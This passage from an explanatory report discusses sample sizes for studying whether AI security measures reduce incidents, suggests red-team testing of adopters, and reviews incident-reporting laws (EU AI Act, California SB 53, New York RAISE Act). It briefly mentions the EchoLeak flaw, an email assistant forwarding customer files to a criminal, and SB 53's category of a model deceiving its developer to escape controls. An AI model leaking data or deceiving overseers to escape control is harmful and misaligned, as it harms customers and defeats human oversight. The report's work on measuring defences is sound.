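In the second row, the measures halve the risk but only half of the adopters put them in place, so the group's rate falls only to 3% and the study needs more than four times as many organisations. The 1.54% in the third row is the rate of all cyber insurance claims at the insurer Coalition in 2025, from Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026). Claims for attacks on AI systems must be much rarer, so a study that counted only those might need a sample closer to the one in the last row. Coalition has over 100,000 policyholders, so a large insurer might be able to run even that study, if enough of its customers use AI in similar ways.

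Shared suppliers would increase the required sample size further. If 20 organisations use the same assistant, one flaw can affect all of them, so they provide less information than 20 independent cases. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of organisations per supplier and ρ measures how strongly their incidents are correlated. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.02, the 1,140 becomes about 1,570. A supplier may also fix a flaw for everyone, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak. Such a fix protects the waiting group too, which makes the catalogue look less useful.

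A smaller study could come first, in which independent testers attack every organisation in the same way. If they succeeded against 60% of the organisations still waiting to adopt and 40% of the adopters, about 100 organisations per group would be enough to detect the difference. The study would measure how well adopters resist test attacks, not whether they suffer fewer real incidents, but nobody seems to have done even this for AI.

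### Could incident-reporting laws supply the data?

New laws will produce some reports, but mostly of events far more serious than a leaked mailbox. Sidhu and colleagues, who compare the laws' definitions, say the EU AI Act covers serious incidents, including deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Companies have between two and 15 days to report, depending on the harm. Near misses don't count. According to Emerging Europe, the EU has postponed its obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 for one group and August 2028 for another, so it will probably be some time before there are enough reports to be useful.

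California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Theft of model weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. The law also covers one kind of event that may precede any harm, a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition. Under these rules, an insurer whose email assistant forwarded a thousand customers' files to a criminal would normally have no AI incident to report, though it might have duties under privacy law.

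The small number of frontier developers also makes it impractical to compare adopters with non-adopters in California and New York. The EU's reports could eventually cover many more organisations. Sidhu and colleagues include documented safeguards among the records that can help investigators understand an incident, so regulators could reasonably use a reporting form to ask which measures were running at the time and which catalogue edition they came from. They would then have to ask the same question of a sample of organisations that had no incident, because a database of victims alone would repeat the problem with IBM's 97%.
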